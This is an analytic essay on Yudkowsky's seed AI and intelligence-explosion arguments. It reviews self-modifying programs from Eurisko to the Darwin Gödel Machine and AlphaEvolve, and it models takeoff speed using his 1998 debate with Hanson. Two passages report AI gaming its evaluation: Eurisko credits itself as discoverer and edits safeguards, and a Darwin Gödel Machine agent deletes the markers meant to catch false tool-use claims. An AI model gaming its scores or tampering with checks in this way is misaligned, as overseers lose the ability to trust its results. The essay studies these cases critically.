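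Extra hardware, fast chips and perfect copying are available to almost any program, whatever its design. A sense for code and access to its own workings help an AI redesign itself only if it can understand those workings. The last item on the list, which matters most to the argument, therefore requires an intelligible design. In 2006, Yudkowsky said many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the chapter, although he still considered it a decent hypothesis about the evolution of human intelligence.

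### Readable code and trained networks

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan* that a seed AI would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He rejected the idea that a few simple principles would produce intelligence if combined with a lot of hardware or knowledge.

Yudkowsky did have a use for neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. His 1998 design had a section on them and on evolving programs, called "Pattern-catchers". He wanted evolving processes to be small parts inside the AI and did not propose to mutate the whole AI. In 2002 he granted that people could train a neural network on any problem simple enough for the available computing power. But he counted such networks among the standalone tools of traditional AI, and wrote that these tools were no substitute for intelligence.

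The leading AI systems of the 2020s are much closer to the recipe he rejected. Their programmers write a comparatively short program that defines a network with billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it makes fewer errors. The resulting abilities, including any knowledge of French or chess, are stored almost entirely in the weights rather than in the source code.

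If such a system reads its own source code, it finds instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers. It can make those instructions run faster, as the compiler did with its own, but to redesign itself in Yudkowsky's sense it would have to know what the numbers do. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) as opaque, possibly permanently.

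This is strong evidence that capable AI does not require hand-designed intelligence, but it can't show that Yudkowsky's design would have failed, because nobody finished building it.

It also affects the assumption that a mind can understand its own design. Yudkowsky had a good reply to the old worry that nothing can contain a complete model of itself. He saw a weak AI trying to understand itself as one case of a weak AI trying to understand any complicated system, which it could do one small part at a time. Elisson's programmers were also going to explain its design to it. People who train a neural network can't provide that explanation, because its abilities came from training and not from their design. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI is "native to the world of programming", and a trained network may well be good at programming, but it has no more built-in understanding of its own weights than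 a person has of their own neurons.

The training procedure, the layout of the network and the software that selects the data are still ordinary, readable code, and a network that can program can improve them. But benefiting from those improvements usually requires training a new network or retraining the old one, which takes time, hardware and data. The seed AI Yudkowsky imagined could rewrite a module and run it immediately.

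Yudkowsky also assumed that better code was the main thing missing, although some of his earlier writing suggests otherwise. In *Singularity Analysis*, he allowed that raw computing power might matter as much as all the complexities of architecture, and that even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of the human brain. Limited computing power could hold the AI back at almost any level. If so, a small team with an excellent design might lack the hardware to run it, and a better-funded team with a worse design could succeed first.

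A rewrite that let an AI do the same work with a tenth of the computing power would still be worth about five years of hardware progress, at the doubling rate Yudkowsky used. An AI that kept finding such rewrites would improve much faster than its hardware, but after a single rewrite its progress would soon depend on new chips again.

### Drexler's objection

Drexler, whose work on nanotechnology had helped set Yudkowsky's deadline, doubted that a program needed to redesign itself. He started from how developers produce AI systems. When a company wants a better translation program, its researchers choose a design, gather data, then train and test a new system. The old translator takes no part in the work. Other AI systems could learn to do each of these tasks.

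As AI systems take over more of the research, AI technology improves faster, and so do the systems doing the research. Drexler accepted that this improvement could become recursive, but it would happen across many separate systems, none of which would have to alter itself. He concluded that strongly self-modifying agents would become less useful even as they became easier to build. By the time anyone built one, the world would probably already have superintelligent AI services.

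Yudkowsky's best argument for self-redesign, from 2002, was that it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that people could build an AI and improve it to roughly human level, but that this AI could never learn to improve its own code. If human programmers can do the job, an equally capable AI should be able to do it too. This is a persuasive argument that a human-level AI could improve itself, but it isn't a reason to prefer a self-modifying AI to a better research process.

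It also leaves open how long the improvement would last. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall observed that self-improving programs had so far stalled at disappointingly low levels. He thought the crucial question was whether there is some level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. An AI that equals its programmers may not have reached that level, since the programmers may not have reached it either.

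A better reply to Drexler doesn't depend on a program improving itself. For progress to accelerate as Yudkowsky expected, AI systems have to get better at producing better AI systems, but the improved program can be either a modified version of the old one or a new one. Drexler accepts that this can happen. He also argues that human oversight need not slow it down, so he can't rely on human supervisors to keep the pace moderate. A company that ran the whole research process on its own computers and kept the results secret would have much of what Yudkowsky wanted from Elisson.

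The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that AI systems can design better AI systems. This is closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine than to a seed AI, and it gives less support to the idea of a single winner. When a program rewrites its own code, no other program gets the improvement unless somebody copies it. A research process that depends on many tools, suppliers and employees gives rivals far more chances to learn how each improvement works.

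## What self-modifying programs have achieved

Programmers have built self-modifying programs since the 1970s. None became a seed AI in the strict sense of *The Plan*, but they varied in how close they came. Some only made themselves faster, others improved their rules for making new rules, and a few changed their own design using some representation of what the parts were for.

### Eurisko

Yudkowsky praised Eurisko in *The Plan*. He counted a program as promising if it did at least one thing no human had done, and he thought Eurisko had done so in both games and circuit design.

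Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 to fix a weakness in an earlier program, AM. AM had started from simple ideas about sets and reached numbers and primes, guided by a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. But it couldn't invent new heuristics to suit each new field it reached. Lenat tried letting the heuristics work on one another, and the results were terrible.

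Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, blamed the way he had written the rules. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, both blocks of Lisp code so long that almost any change broke them. Over six years he split the blocks into many small labelled slots, such as one for what to print at the end, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. After that, small changes often produced working rules.

In one of Lenat's examples, Eurisko used one heuristic to change another. It had a heuristic for generalizing anything that had succeeded many times, and it applied this to a successful heuristic called H12. H12 began with a quick check of whether it might be relevant, in which several conditions all had to hold. Eurisko replaced the "and" between these conditions with "or". The new version passed the check much more often but was relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several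 rules that would have prevented the mistake, followed each only some of the time, and recorded how they did. One rule that survived was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

This is a clear case of rules improving rules. Lenat had hoped for more and also let Eurisko edit its main control loop, but he wrote that its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

Another rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that it did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The rules could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he moved a small part of the code to where they could not change it.

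### Fleets, circuits and Lenat's share

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten settings each, or about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat described the game to the program in 146 hand-written entries and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

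Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire, and its opponent lost 5 out of about 20. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

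Lenat acknowledged that the program had discovered loopholes in the rules but very little about naval warfare. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. The two wins are good evidence that a program could search a space people had barely explored, but not that it understood its own designs well enough to improve itself.

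By Lenat's account, Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. After every twelve hours or so, he went through the results, deleted rules he considered bad and rewarded those he understood and liked, making more than a hundred rounds of correction in all. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Eurisko worked on designs for chips with components stacked in three dimensions. Lenat first had it work at the level of charge moving through materials, where it quickly reinvented well-known components such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer advising him, judged this level too low, so they moved the program to a higher one. Heuristics about symmetry then led it to a small device that computed two logical functions at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search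 took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

Eurisko did worse in fields that people had already explored. In 500 hours, it evaluated a thousand new mathematical concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, but it produced no powerful new heuristics for mathematics.

It also tried to improve its own Lisp code by replacing one test of equality with a similar but faster one. Most of these substitutions caused errors, but a few made the program faster, as an optimizing compiler can do when it compiles its own code.

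### Why it stalled

Lenat came to think that both programs had failed for lack of knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Edward Feigenbaum, a fellow AI researcher, compared them to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Lenat had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the program's ability to learn new ways of representing ideas. He now believed that a program had to know a large part of what everyone knows before it could learn quickly by itself. He and Feigenbaum proposed to enter that knowledge by hand in the Cyc project, which would take an estimated 200 person-years of labour and $50 million.

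Ken Haase of MIT, who had reimplemented parts of AM and Eurisko, found a different kind of limit. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that a program can keep discovering things only if it can use each new concept as material for the next. He showed that AM had violated this condition because the rule that took it from sets to numbers produced an object the same rule could not process, so AM used the rule only once.

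Yudkowsky gave his own explanation in a 2008 essay from his debate with Robin Hanson. He thought nobody should have been surprised that Eurisko's improvements to itself had not led to enough further improvements, because the program had not started with human intelligence plus access to its own code. Its changes were either blind or produced by simple rules, and it lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. This fits the fleet game well, because Lenat supplied some of that insight every morning.

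It is also a considerable retreat from 1999, when Yudkowsky had written that matching Eurisko should be enough for the first stages of his plan. If a program needs humanlike insight before self-modification is worth much, then we can learn little from Eurisko about what a more intelligent program could do. Eurisko does show that a program needs more than access to its own rules.

The three explanations are compatible, but nobody ran the experiments that could have distinguished between them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for AI but a failure of method, because no one had done follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. Such studies would have been difficult for Eurisko because Lenat kept its code to himself.

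Eurisko's code turned up in 2023, after Lenat's death. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, described how a file name in Lenat's thesis led to his old Stanford directories, which had been password-protected during his lifetime. Another enthusiast later got Eurisko running almost unchanged. So the program was real and reasonably complete, which some people had begun to question. A working copy does not confirm the tournament story, though. Somebody would have to run the fleet search again, preferably without the morning corrections, to find out what Eurisko's 40 per cent amounted to.

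Yudkowsky had predicted in *The Plan* that a thousand programmers would be playing with the code if it were available. White_Flame expected that people would get it running but would have to rebuild it completely before extending it.

### The Gödel machine

Most of Eurisko's changes to itself were guesses. In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile.

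The machine starts with some ordinary program for doing its job, a formal description of its own code and hardware, a set of assumptions about its environment, and a measure of success, *U*. While the ordinary program works, a second part searches through possible proofs. It is looking for new code *p* such that

E[*U* | switch to *p* now] > E[*U* | keep the present code and go on searching],

where E means the expected value. When it finds such a proof, the machine installs *p*. The new code may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

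The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain now if waiting has a higher expected value, and Schmidhuber could argue that each switch is the best available given the machine's assumptions. This answers O'Regan's old complaint that self-optimization is circular, because *U* is defined outside the code the machine is meant to improve.

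The proofs are hard to find. If each line of a proof allows ten possible next lines, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of fifty lines, and useful ones may be much longer. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof within the machine's system, so the machine will miss some good rewrites however long it searches.

Even a modest improvement can be very hard to state formally. Suppose a programming assistant would fix more bugs if it read the error message before the code. A person can test this on a hundred bugs in an afternoon. To prove it, the machine would need an exact description of the bugs it will meet and how it will respond to them. Proof suits changes that can be specified completely, such as a faster sorting routine, and those are mostly the kind of change a compiler makes.

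*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine as elusive until powerful agents based on language models arrived. This overstates the agents' achievement, because they replace the proof that made the design special with a test. A change that passes a hundred tests may still do harm on the next hundred. The Gödel machine is capable of all three kinds of self-improvement in theory, but it has remained a definition of the ideal.

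### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and it can write code on request. An agent built on one also has scaffolding, the ordinary program around the model that supplies its instructions, gives it tools and controls how its answers are used. Scaffolding is readable code, so a model can rewrite it, which it can't do with its own weights.

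Eric Zelikman and colleagues built a self-improving program, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. They wrote a short "improver" that took a program and a measure of success, prompted a language model for several better versions, and returned the one that scored highest. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs.

With GPT-4 as the model, the average score rose over a few rounds. The new improvers used search methods such as simulated annealing, which accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck, and genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop lowered the average score. Yudkowsky's account of Eurisko would lead one to expect roughly this dependence on the model.

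*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that STOP changed the scaffolding and left the model fixed. The researchers also supplied the tasks, the scoring and a limit on how many times an improver could call the model. They said that this was not full recursive self-improvement. STOP is an example of rules improving rules, with a far better source of suggestions than Eurisko had. The search methods were standard and presumably appeared in GPT-4's training text, so STOP's success is weak evidence that such a loop can invent new ones.

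### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to a complete coding agent. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, usually a high scorer but sometimes a less successful one, and has it modify its own code. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the result as a growing tree that explores many paths at once. Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change that doesn't help immediately may make a later improvement possible.

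The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that a correct solution must pass. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the sampled problems, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 a round. Most of the money went to running the agents on test problems, because the only way to find out whether a change helped was to try it.

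The agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, learned to produce several solutions and choose among them, and kept a record of earlier failed attempts. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the gains weren't specific to one model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. This version improved too, but its gains tapered off sooner than the full system's. The comparison is the best evidence for recursion in the experiment, because it separates the benefit of having better agents make the modifications from the benefit of trying many modifications. However, it rests on very few runs, and the full system stopped at 80 rounds, so we don't know when its gains would have leveled off.

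The system could change the tools around the model, but the model's weights, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Within those limits, it went further than Eurisko towards redesign. The model could read a record of a failure, identify the tool responsible and write a better one, which is close to the third level on Yudkowsky's 2002 scale.

It also gamed its score, as Eurisko had. The researchers asked it to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't, and scored it on markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. In both programs, people supplied the measure of success, and it was reliable only where the program couldn't tamper with it.

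### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, modifies other programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. Google's Gemini language models generate edits, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for the next round.

Its best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. DeepMind gave no dollar cost but reported that thousands of model queries were enough, where an earlier system had needed millions.

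Mathematicians outside DeepMind can check a multiplication method line by line, but the engineering results are DeepMind's own figures. A scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

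The last result comes closest to self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) proposes counting a code change as self-evolution only if it persistently changes how the system solves later tasks. A better multiplication method does not meet that test by itself. Faster training meets it only weakly, since it makes the next Gemini cheaper to produce but no more intelligent. If each generation of the model cut training time by another 1 per cent, ten generations would cut it by less than 10 per cent in total.

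DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of this loop took months. AlphaEvolve can invent algorithms that people had missed for decades, which is much more than a compiler does, but the evidence so far shows it improving itself only in the way a compiler does.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems try to let programs edit parts that earlier systems held fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't edit the human-written procedure for diagnosing failures and proposing changes. Hyperagents, a 2026 system from Zhang and colleagues, has one agent that does the task and a second that improves the first, and the second can also be edited. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this approach produced gains in several domains. Hyperagents is the clearest recent case of rules improving rules, because the program can change how it looks for its next improvement. People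 still choose the tasks used to judge whether a change was good.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses which agent to modify next. Its designers found that the agents with the best test scores did not always have the best descendants. They therefore rated each agent by how well its whole line of descendants performed, a measure they called "clade-level metaproductivity". In his first premise, Yudkowsky mostly treats skill at a task and skill at self-improvement as one thing, and he had good reason to when the task was programming. The mismatch suggests that even then, an agent can be better at the task without being better at self-improvement.

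*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes another project, ELITE, which reduces the need for testing by building the next agent without running candidates on any tasks. It reads the code of existing agents, reasons about what their mechanisms do and combines those mechanisms into a new agent. People can still test the finished agent, but test scores don't guide the search.

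Of these programs, ELITE is closest in method to what Yudkowsky wanted from a seed AI, because it chooses changes by working out what the parts are for. However, it lacks the protection that tests provide against plausible changes that don't work. The parts it can understand are still scaffolding, such as how an agent stores its notes or selects its tools, not the trained network that does the understanding.

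## Whether each gain in intelligence pays for the next

A program that can redesign itself may still run out of improvements, as Eurisko did. The second premise is that a seed AI would keep finding them, with each gain in intelligence helping it find another, for long enough to carry it from below human intelligence to far above. In 1998 Yudkowsky called the level where this starts the "Transcend Point". Above that level, a gain in intelligence makes the program more efficient, so it gets more intelligence out of the same computing power, and the added efficiency is enough to produce the next gain.

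### The exchange with Robin Hanson

On 8 September 1998 Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, asked on the Extropians list what Yudkowsky's growth estimates were based on, if not comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. People had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, and Hanson thought that record counted against an intelligence explosion. He argued that more intelligent creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy and valuable ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. In his view, large, easy gains are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. (He also thought growth is shared across a whole economy, which bears on the third premise.) He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long run of big, easy improvements when nothing else had.

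Yudkowsky replied the same day. He expected a seed AI to progress in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and to improve slowly only when people helped it or gave it more computing power. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either adds enough efficiency to keep the self-improvement going or doesn't, so progress is either easy or very hard. He said all AI programs at the time behaved this way, and that the history of AI was a few big successes among many failures. He accepted Hanson's account of human evolution only for the last 50,000 years. He thought that before then, long periods of stability had alternated with sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

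Two days later, Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if AI had advanced through half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Since this plainly wasn't so, he concluded that the field must depend on many small insights that take years to accumulate. He added that Lenat himself had drawn this lesson from Eurisko.

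Yudkowsky promptly wrote the page, with one sentence for each of five AI programs or methods. He also summarized general relativity in two sentences and noted that understanding them takes years. He thought Lenat was wrong and that the Cyc project was failing because it relied on small insights. The physics example answers Hanson's test well, since a short idea can still take years to learn. But it also implies that a big insight is useless until somebody has done years of work, and a seed AI would have to do that work too.

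They also disagreed about what the Cro-Magnon example showed. Hanson argued that breakthroughs of this kind had raised growth rates rather than levels, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that population was the wrong measure. He argued that evolution had made people more intelligent, and their intelligence had then expanded their culture and numbers, but it had not improved evolution or itself, so history contained no example of the loop he was describing.

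Yudkowsky soon agreed that history couldn't support his side either. On 17 September Hanson listed comparisons, including economic growth, scientific progress and computer hardware, and asked which ones he would accept. Yudkowsky accepted none, saying that reasoning by analogy was worthless whichever side used it and that he was not arguing from the Cro-Magnons. He predicted a very fast climb from about five times human intelligence to billions of times, and said that understanding the reasons to believe this required technical knowledge. He described his theory as advanced enough to disprove other people's predictions but not to prove his own. Without the analogies, the premise depended on the either-or argument and on his mental model of a program that nobody had built.

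### Whether progress would stop at human level

In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the best objection anyone had raised was Max More's doubt that human-level AI would lead straight to superintelligence. He admitted that all humans operate at roughly the same level, which might be a coincidence or a bottleneck for every kind of mind. He wrote that the same level would be a reasonable guess for where AIs might stop improving.

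He guessed otherwise for two reasons. First, human evolution had no self-improving loop. Second, he thought the phrase "human-equivalent AI" was misleading. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and exactness, so it would already be well beyond people. An AI that only equalled people overall would still lack some human abilities, and could go on to acquire them.

In *The Plan*, Yudkowsky goes further by comparing modern humans and Neanderthals as programmers, which implies that progress would speed up around the human level. If a modest change to the brain did make that much difference, it was very valuable, but not necessarily easy to find, and evolution took hundreds of thousands of years to find it. A self-improving program needs gains that are both useful and easy enough to find.

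It is reasonable to think that nothing special happens to an AI at the human level, but that is no reason to expect it to pass that level quickly. Chess programs kept improving after they equalled the best human players, but they had taken decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997, and human programmers did most of the improving.

Yudkowsky also described how an AI could stall at human-equivalent ability. If human programmers were more efficient than evolution, they might reach that level with a tenth of the brain's computing power. The program might then have no spare computing power and no better ideas about efficiency than its makers, so it could stay there while computers doubled in power two or three times. He thought it would eventually break through, within ten years at most. A ten-year pause would make the scenario in *The Plan* unworkable, because there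 the outside world learns of the project within days.

AI systems trained on human writing may also improve more slowly near the human level, because that writing contains few examples of thinking better than the best human thinking. Nobody raised this possibility in the 1998 exchange. Such systems can go further where they can check their own answers, as in mathematics and programming, so this limit probably affects some abilities much more than others.

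### Defining a hard takeoff

In his SL4 post of August 2001, Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI has passed human intelligence by a significant margin. He stressed that the term did not refer to whatever happens as soon as an AI starts to modify its own code, though the two might coincide.

By this definition, neither Eurisko nor the Darwin Gödel Machine underwent a hard takeoff, although both edited their own code. A program's rewriting of itself is the beginning of a hard takeoff only if the improvement continues without help and reaches a very high level, and nobody can be certain of that until it has happened.

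The definition also sets no time limit, so a program that improved itself unaided for twenty years and ended far above human intelligence would qualify. Later writers often use "hard takeoff" for a transition that takes hours or days. Yudkowsky clearly expected a fast transition too, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

### Adding up the gains

Yudkowsky described the process more exactly later in September, after Hanson complained that the argument was muddled and that mentioning "positive feedback" did not clarify it. Yudkowsky asked readers to hold computing power constant and consider a series of gains, each made possible by the ones before. He supposed that the series had a finite sum, and called the result a bottleneck if the sum was small and a breakthrough if it was large.

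The simplest series of this kind has gains that shrink or grow in a constant ratio. Suppose that the first gain is 10 points on some scale of intelligence and that each later gain is *r* times the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the gains add up to

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … = 10 / (1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 the total is 20, so all the later gains together only equal the first. At *r* = 0.9 the total is 100, and at *r* = 0.99 it is 1,000. At *r* = 1 the program gains 10 points at every step and never stops, and above 1 each gain is larger than the last.

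A hard takeoff does not require *r* to reach 1. If a program must gain 60 points to be well past human intelligence, it will get there with a ratio of 0.9 but fall far short with a ratio of 0.5. Yudkowsky assumed that the sum was finite, so he needed only a total large enough to reach nanotechnology. The either-or argument does not show whether the total would be that large, because a reaction that dies out can still go a long way first.

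A series of gains can also look steady for a long time. At *r* = 0.99, the gains take 69 steps to fall by half, so an observer who saw only the first ten would have trouble telling that they were shrinking. An observer at *r* = 1.01 would have the same trouble telling that they were growing, even though the two programs have entirely different futures.

The ratio between successive gains can also change. Suppose each gain is one and a half times the last through the sixth, and half the last after that. The first six gains rise from 10 to about 76, and anyone extrapolating from them would predict an explosion. But the later gains add only about 76 more in total, and the program stops at about 284. The ratio might fall because the program has used up the improvements its hardware allows, or because the remaining ones need slow experiments. It might rise again if somebody bought more computers.

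When Hanson pressed him on why he ruled out steady progress, Yudkowsky argued that a small optimization is likely to lead to nothing, since the program would be using much the same method again. A large one, he said, frees enough computing power for the program to redesign itself in a major way, which probably leads to another large one. This is plausible for very small and very large optimizations, but he gave no reason why moderate ones should be uncommon. Hanson argued that most improvements are small and still add up.

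### How fast the gains come

The series counts steps but not the time each takes. The usual way to model speed is with a differential equation that gives a quantity's growth rate as a function of its current size. Yudkowsky (1998) used one to defend his either-or claim in *AI big wins*, a message he forwarded to the list on 1 October. He wrote that for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y*′ = *f*(*y*) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp".

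A simple version, in which *I* stands for intelligence and *a* for how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth, is

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*a*.

If *I* = 1 at time zero, the solutions are (1 + *t*/2)² for *a* = 0.5, *e*^*t* for *a* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/2)² for *a* = 1.5.

| Time | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

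With *a* = 1.5, the curve rises sharply and becomes vertical at *t* = 2. With *a* = 0.5, growth keeps slowing in percentage terms, but the curve is never flat. With *a* = 1, growth is exponential. Intelligence doubles at regular intervals forever, with each gain producing the next and no sudden jump.

Yudkowsky gave this middle case in the same message. He described ordinary technological progress by *t*′ = *t*, where *t* is the level of technology, which gives exponential growth. He thought that if technology also raised intelligence, a more realistic equation would be *t*′ = *e*^*t*, which reaches infinity in a finite time. But he did not derive this equation from anything about minds or programs. Three weeks earlier, he had written that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would *not* follow an equation of this kind.

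Hanson had already asked for what was missing, a reason to think strongly increasing returns were the realistic choice. He wrote that a program grows more slowly than an exponential if its returns diminish as it becomes more intelligent. If they increase, it grows faster than an exponential, though growth "may still be very slow for a long time".

Yudkowsky had a better argument that did not depend on the shape of the curve. Computers and brains run at such different speeds that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if a major jump took just long enough to look like steady progress to people. An exponential that doubles every hour looks like a sudden jump to people, and one that doubles every thousand years looks flat.

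He himself noted an exception, that progress might match human speeds without any coincidence if human programmers were setting the pace. People still largely set the pace of AI development, since they decide what to build, make the chips, build the data centres and wait for training runs to finish. The coincidence argument applies only once the program can do without all of these.

### When problems get harder

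On 25 September Hanson proposed a small model that captured the disagreement better than the talk of snaps. The AI always has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it tests and carries out ideas faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so each new success takes more ideas and more work on each. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder.

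With invented figures, this model produces every kind of growth in the dispute. Suppose the first success takes a month and each success makes the AI work 10 per cent faster.

- If each success takes 5 per cent more work than the last, the successes come closer and closer together. The AI would make infinitely many within 22 months.
- If each takes 10 per cent more work, the two effects cancel out. The AI has one success a month for ever and becomes about 93,000 times better in ten years.
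- If each takes 15 per cent more work, the successes get further apart. The AI becomes about fifty times better in ten years and continues to slow down.

A difference of a few percentage points in how quickly the problems get harder separates an explosion from a slowdown, and neither man could measure that rate in 1998.

Yudkowsky welcomed Hanson's argument. He agreed that an AI at any one level of intelligence would have a burst of ideas and then level off, as AM and Eurisko had, but he thought the important question was whether the burst lifted it to a new level. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer at each rung of a ladder, but by less and less as time passes. A climber who can't reach the next rung after four tries almost certainly won't reach it after sixteen, and is stuck there until a person gives it a boost.

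Yudkowsky also explained why human progress looks smoother. Human science has many competent researchers and an occasional genius, so bottlenecks are eventually overcome and no breakthrough builds on itself for long. If all physicists were equally intelligent, he argued, they would not discover Newtonian gravitation until they were all Newtons, and they would then remain Newtons until they all became Einsteins. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress from a single mind of fixed ability, although he admitted that an AI need not be so uniform. A project in which human researchers supervise many copies of a program, each with different instructions, is much more like the ordinary scientific community.

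In another message he added that each jump in intelligence gives the AI a new list of ideas, and that if it can't produce one, the jump was too small. Hanson granted this but pointed out that scientists, firms and economies also add to their lists as they improve, and that their growth had rarely become faster than exponential. The exchange ended without an answer to his question.

Economists now have a standard way to write the question down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts from an equation for the growth of ideas that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

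d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

*A* is the level of technology, *L* the amount of research labour and δ a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is greater than zero and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *L* stays the same, β keeps *A* from growing even exponentially, as Hanson would have expected.

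Now let AI systems do research as well as people, and let *A* measure how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour becomes *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power available, and the equation turns into

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

If *C* is constant, growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. For example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 and the curve becomes vertical in a finite time. With β = 0.9, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate falls. Hanson was right that ideas get harder to find, but a loop can overcome this, as Yudkowsky argued, if λ is large enough relative to β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this version models an explosion in the amount of AI labour but not gains in intelligence, so real growth could be faster if AI also becomes better at thinking.

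### From an either-or to a question of degree

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post in his debate with Hanson. He still thought that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because steady growth needed exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. But he no longer claimed to have an equation for it. He doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, since real progress would include sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls, and the feedback from self-improvement would magnify them.

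This is easier to defend than the claim about every reasonable function, but harder to test. Irregular progress is compatible with both a slow and a fast takeoff. If no equation can describe the process, nobody can use one to show that the middle is narrow.

Yudkowsky also took from the 2008 debate the comparison he later developed in most detail, the nuclear chain reaction. He referred to it repeatedly in the debate, according to *Why AI may not foom*, a later LessWrong essay. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he used the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to introduce a quantity *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

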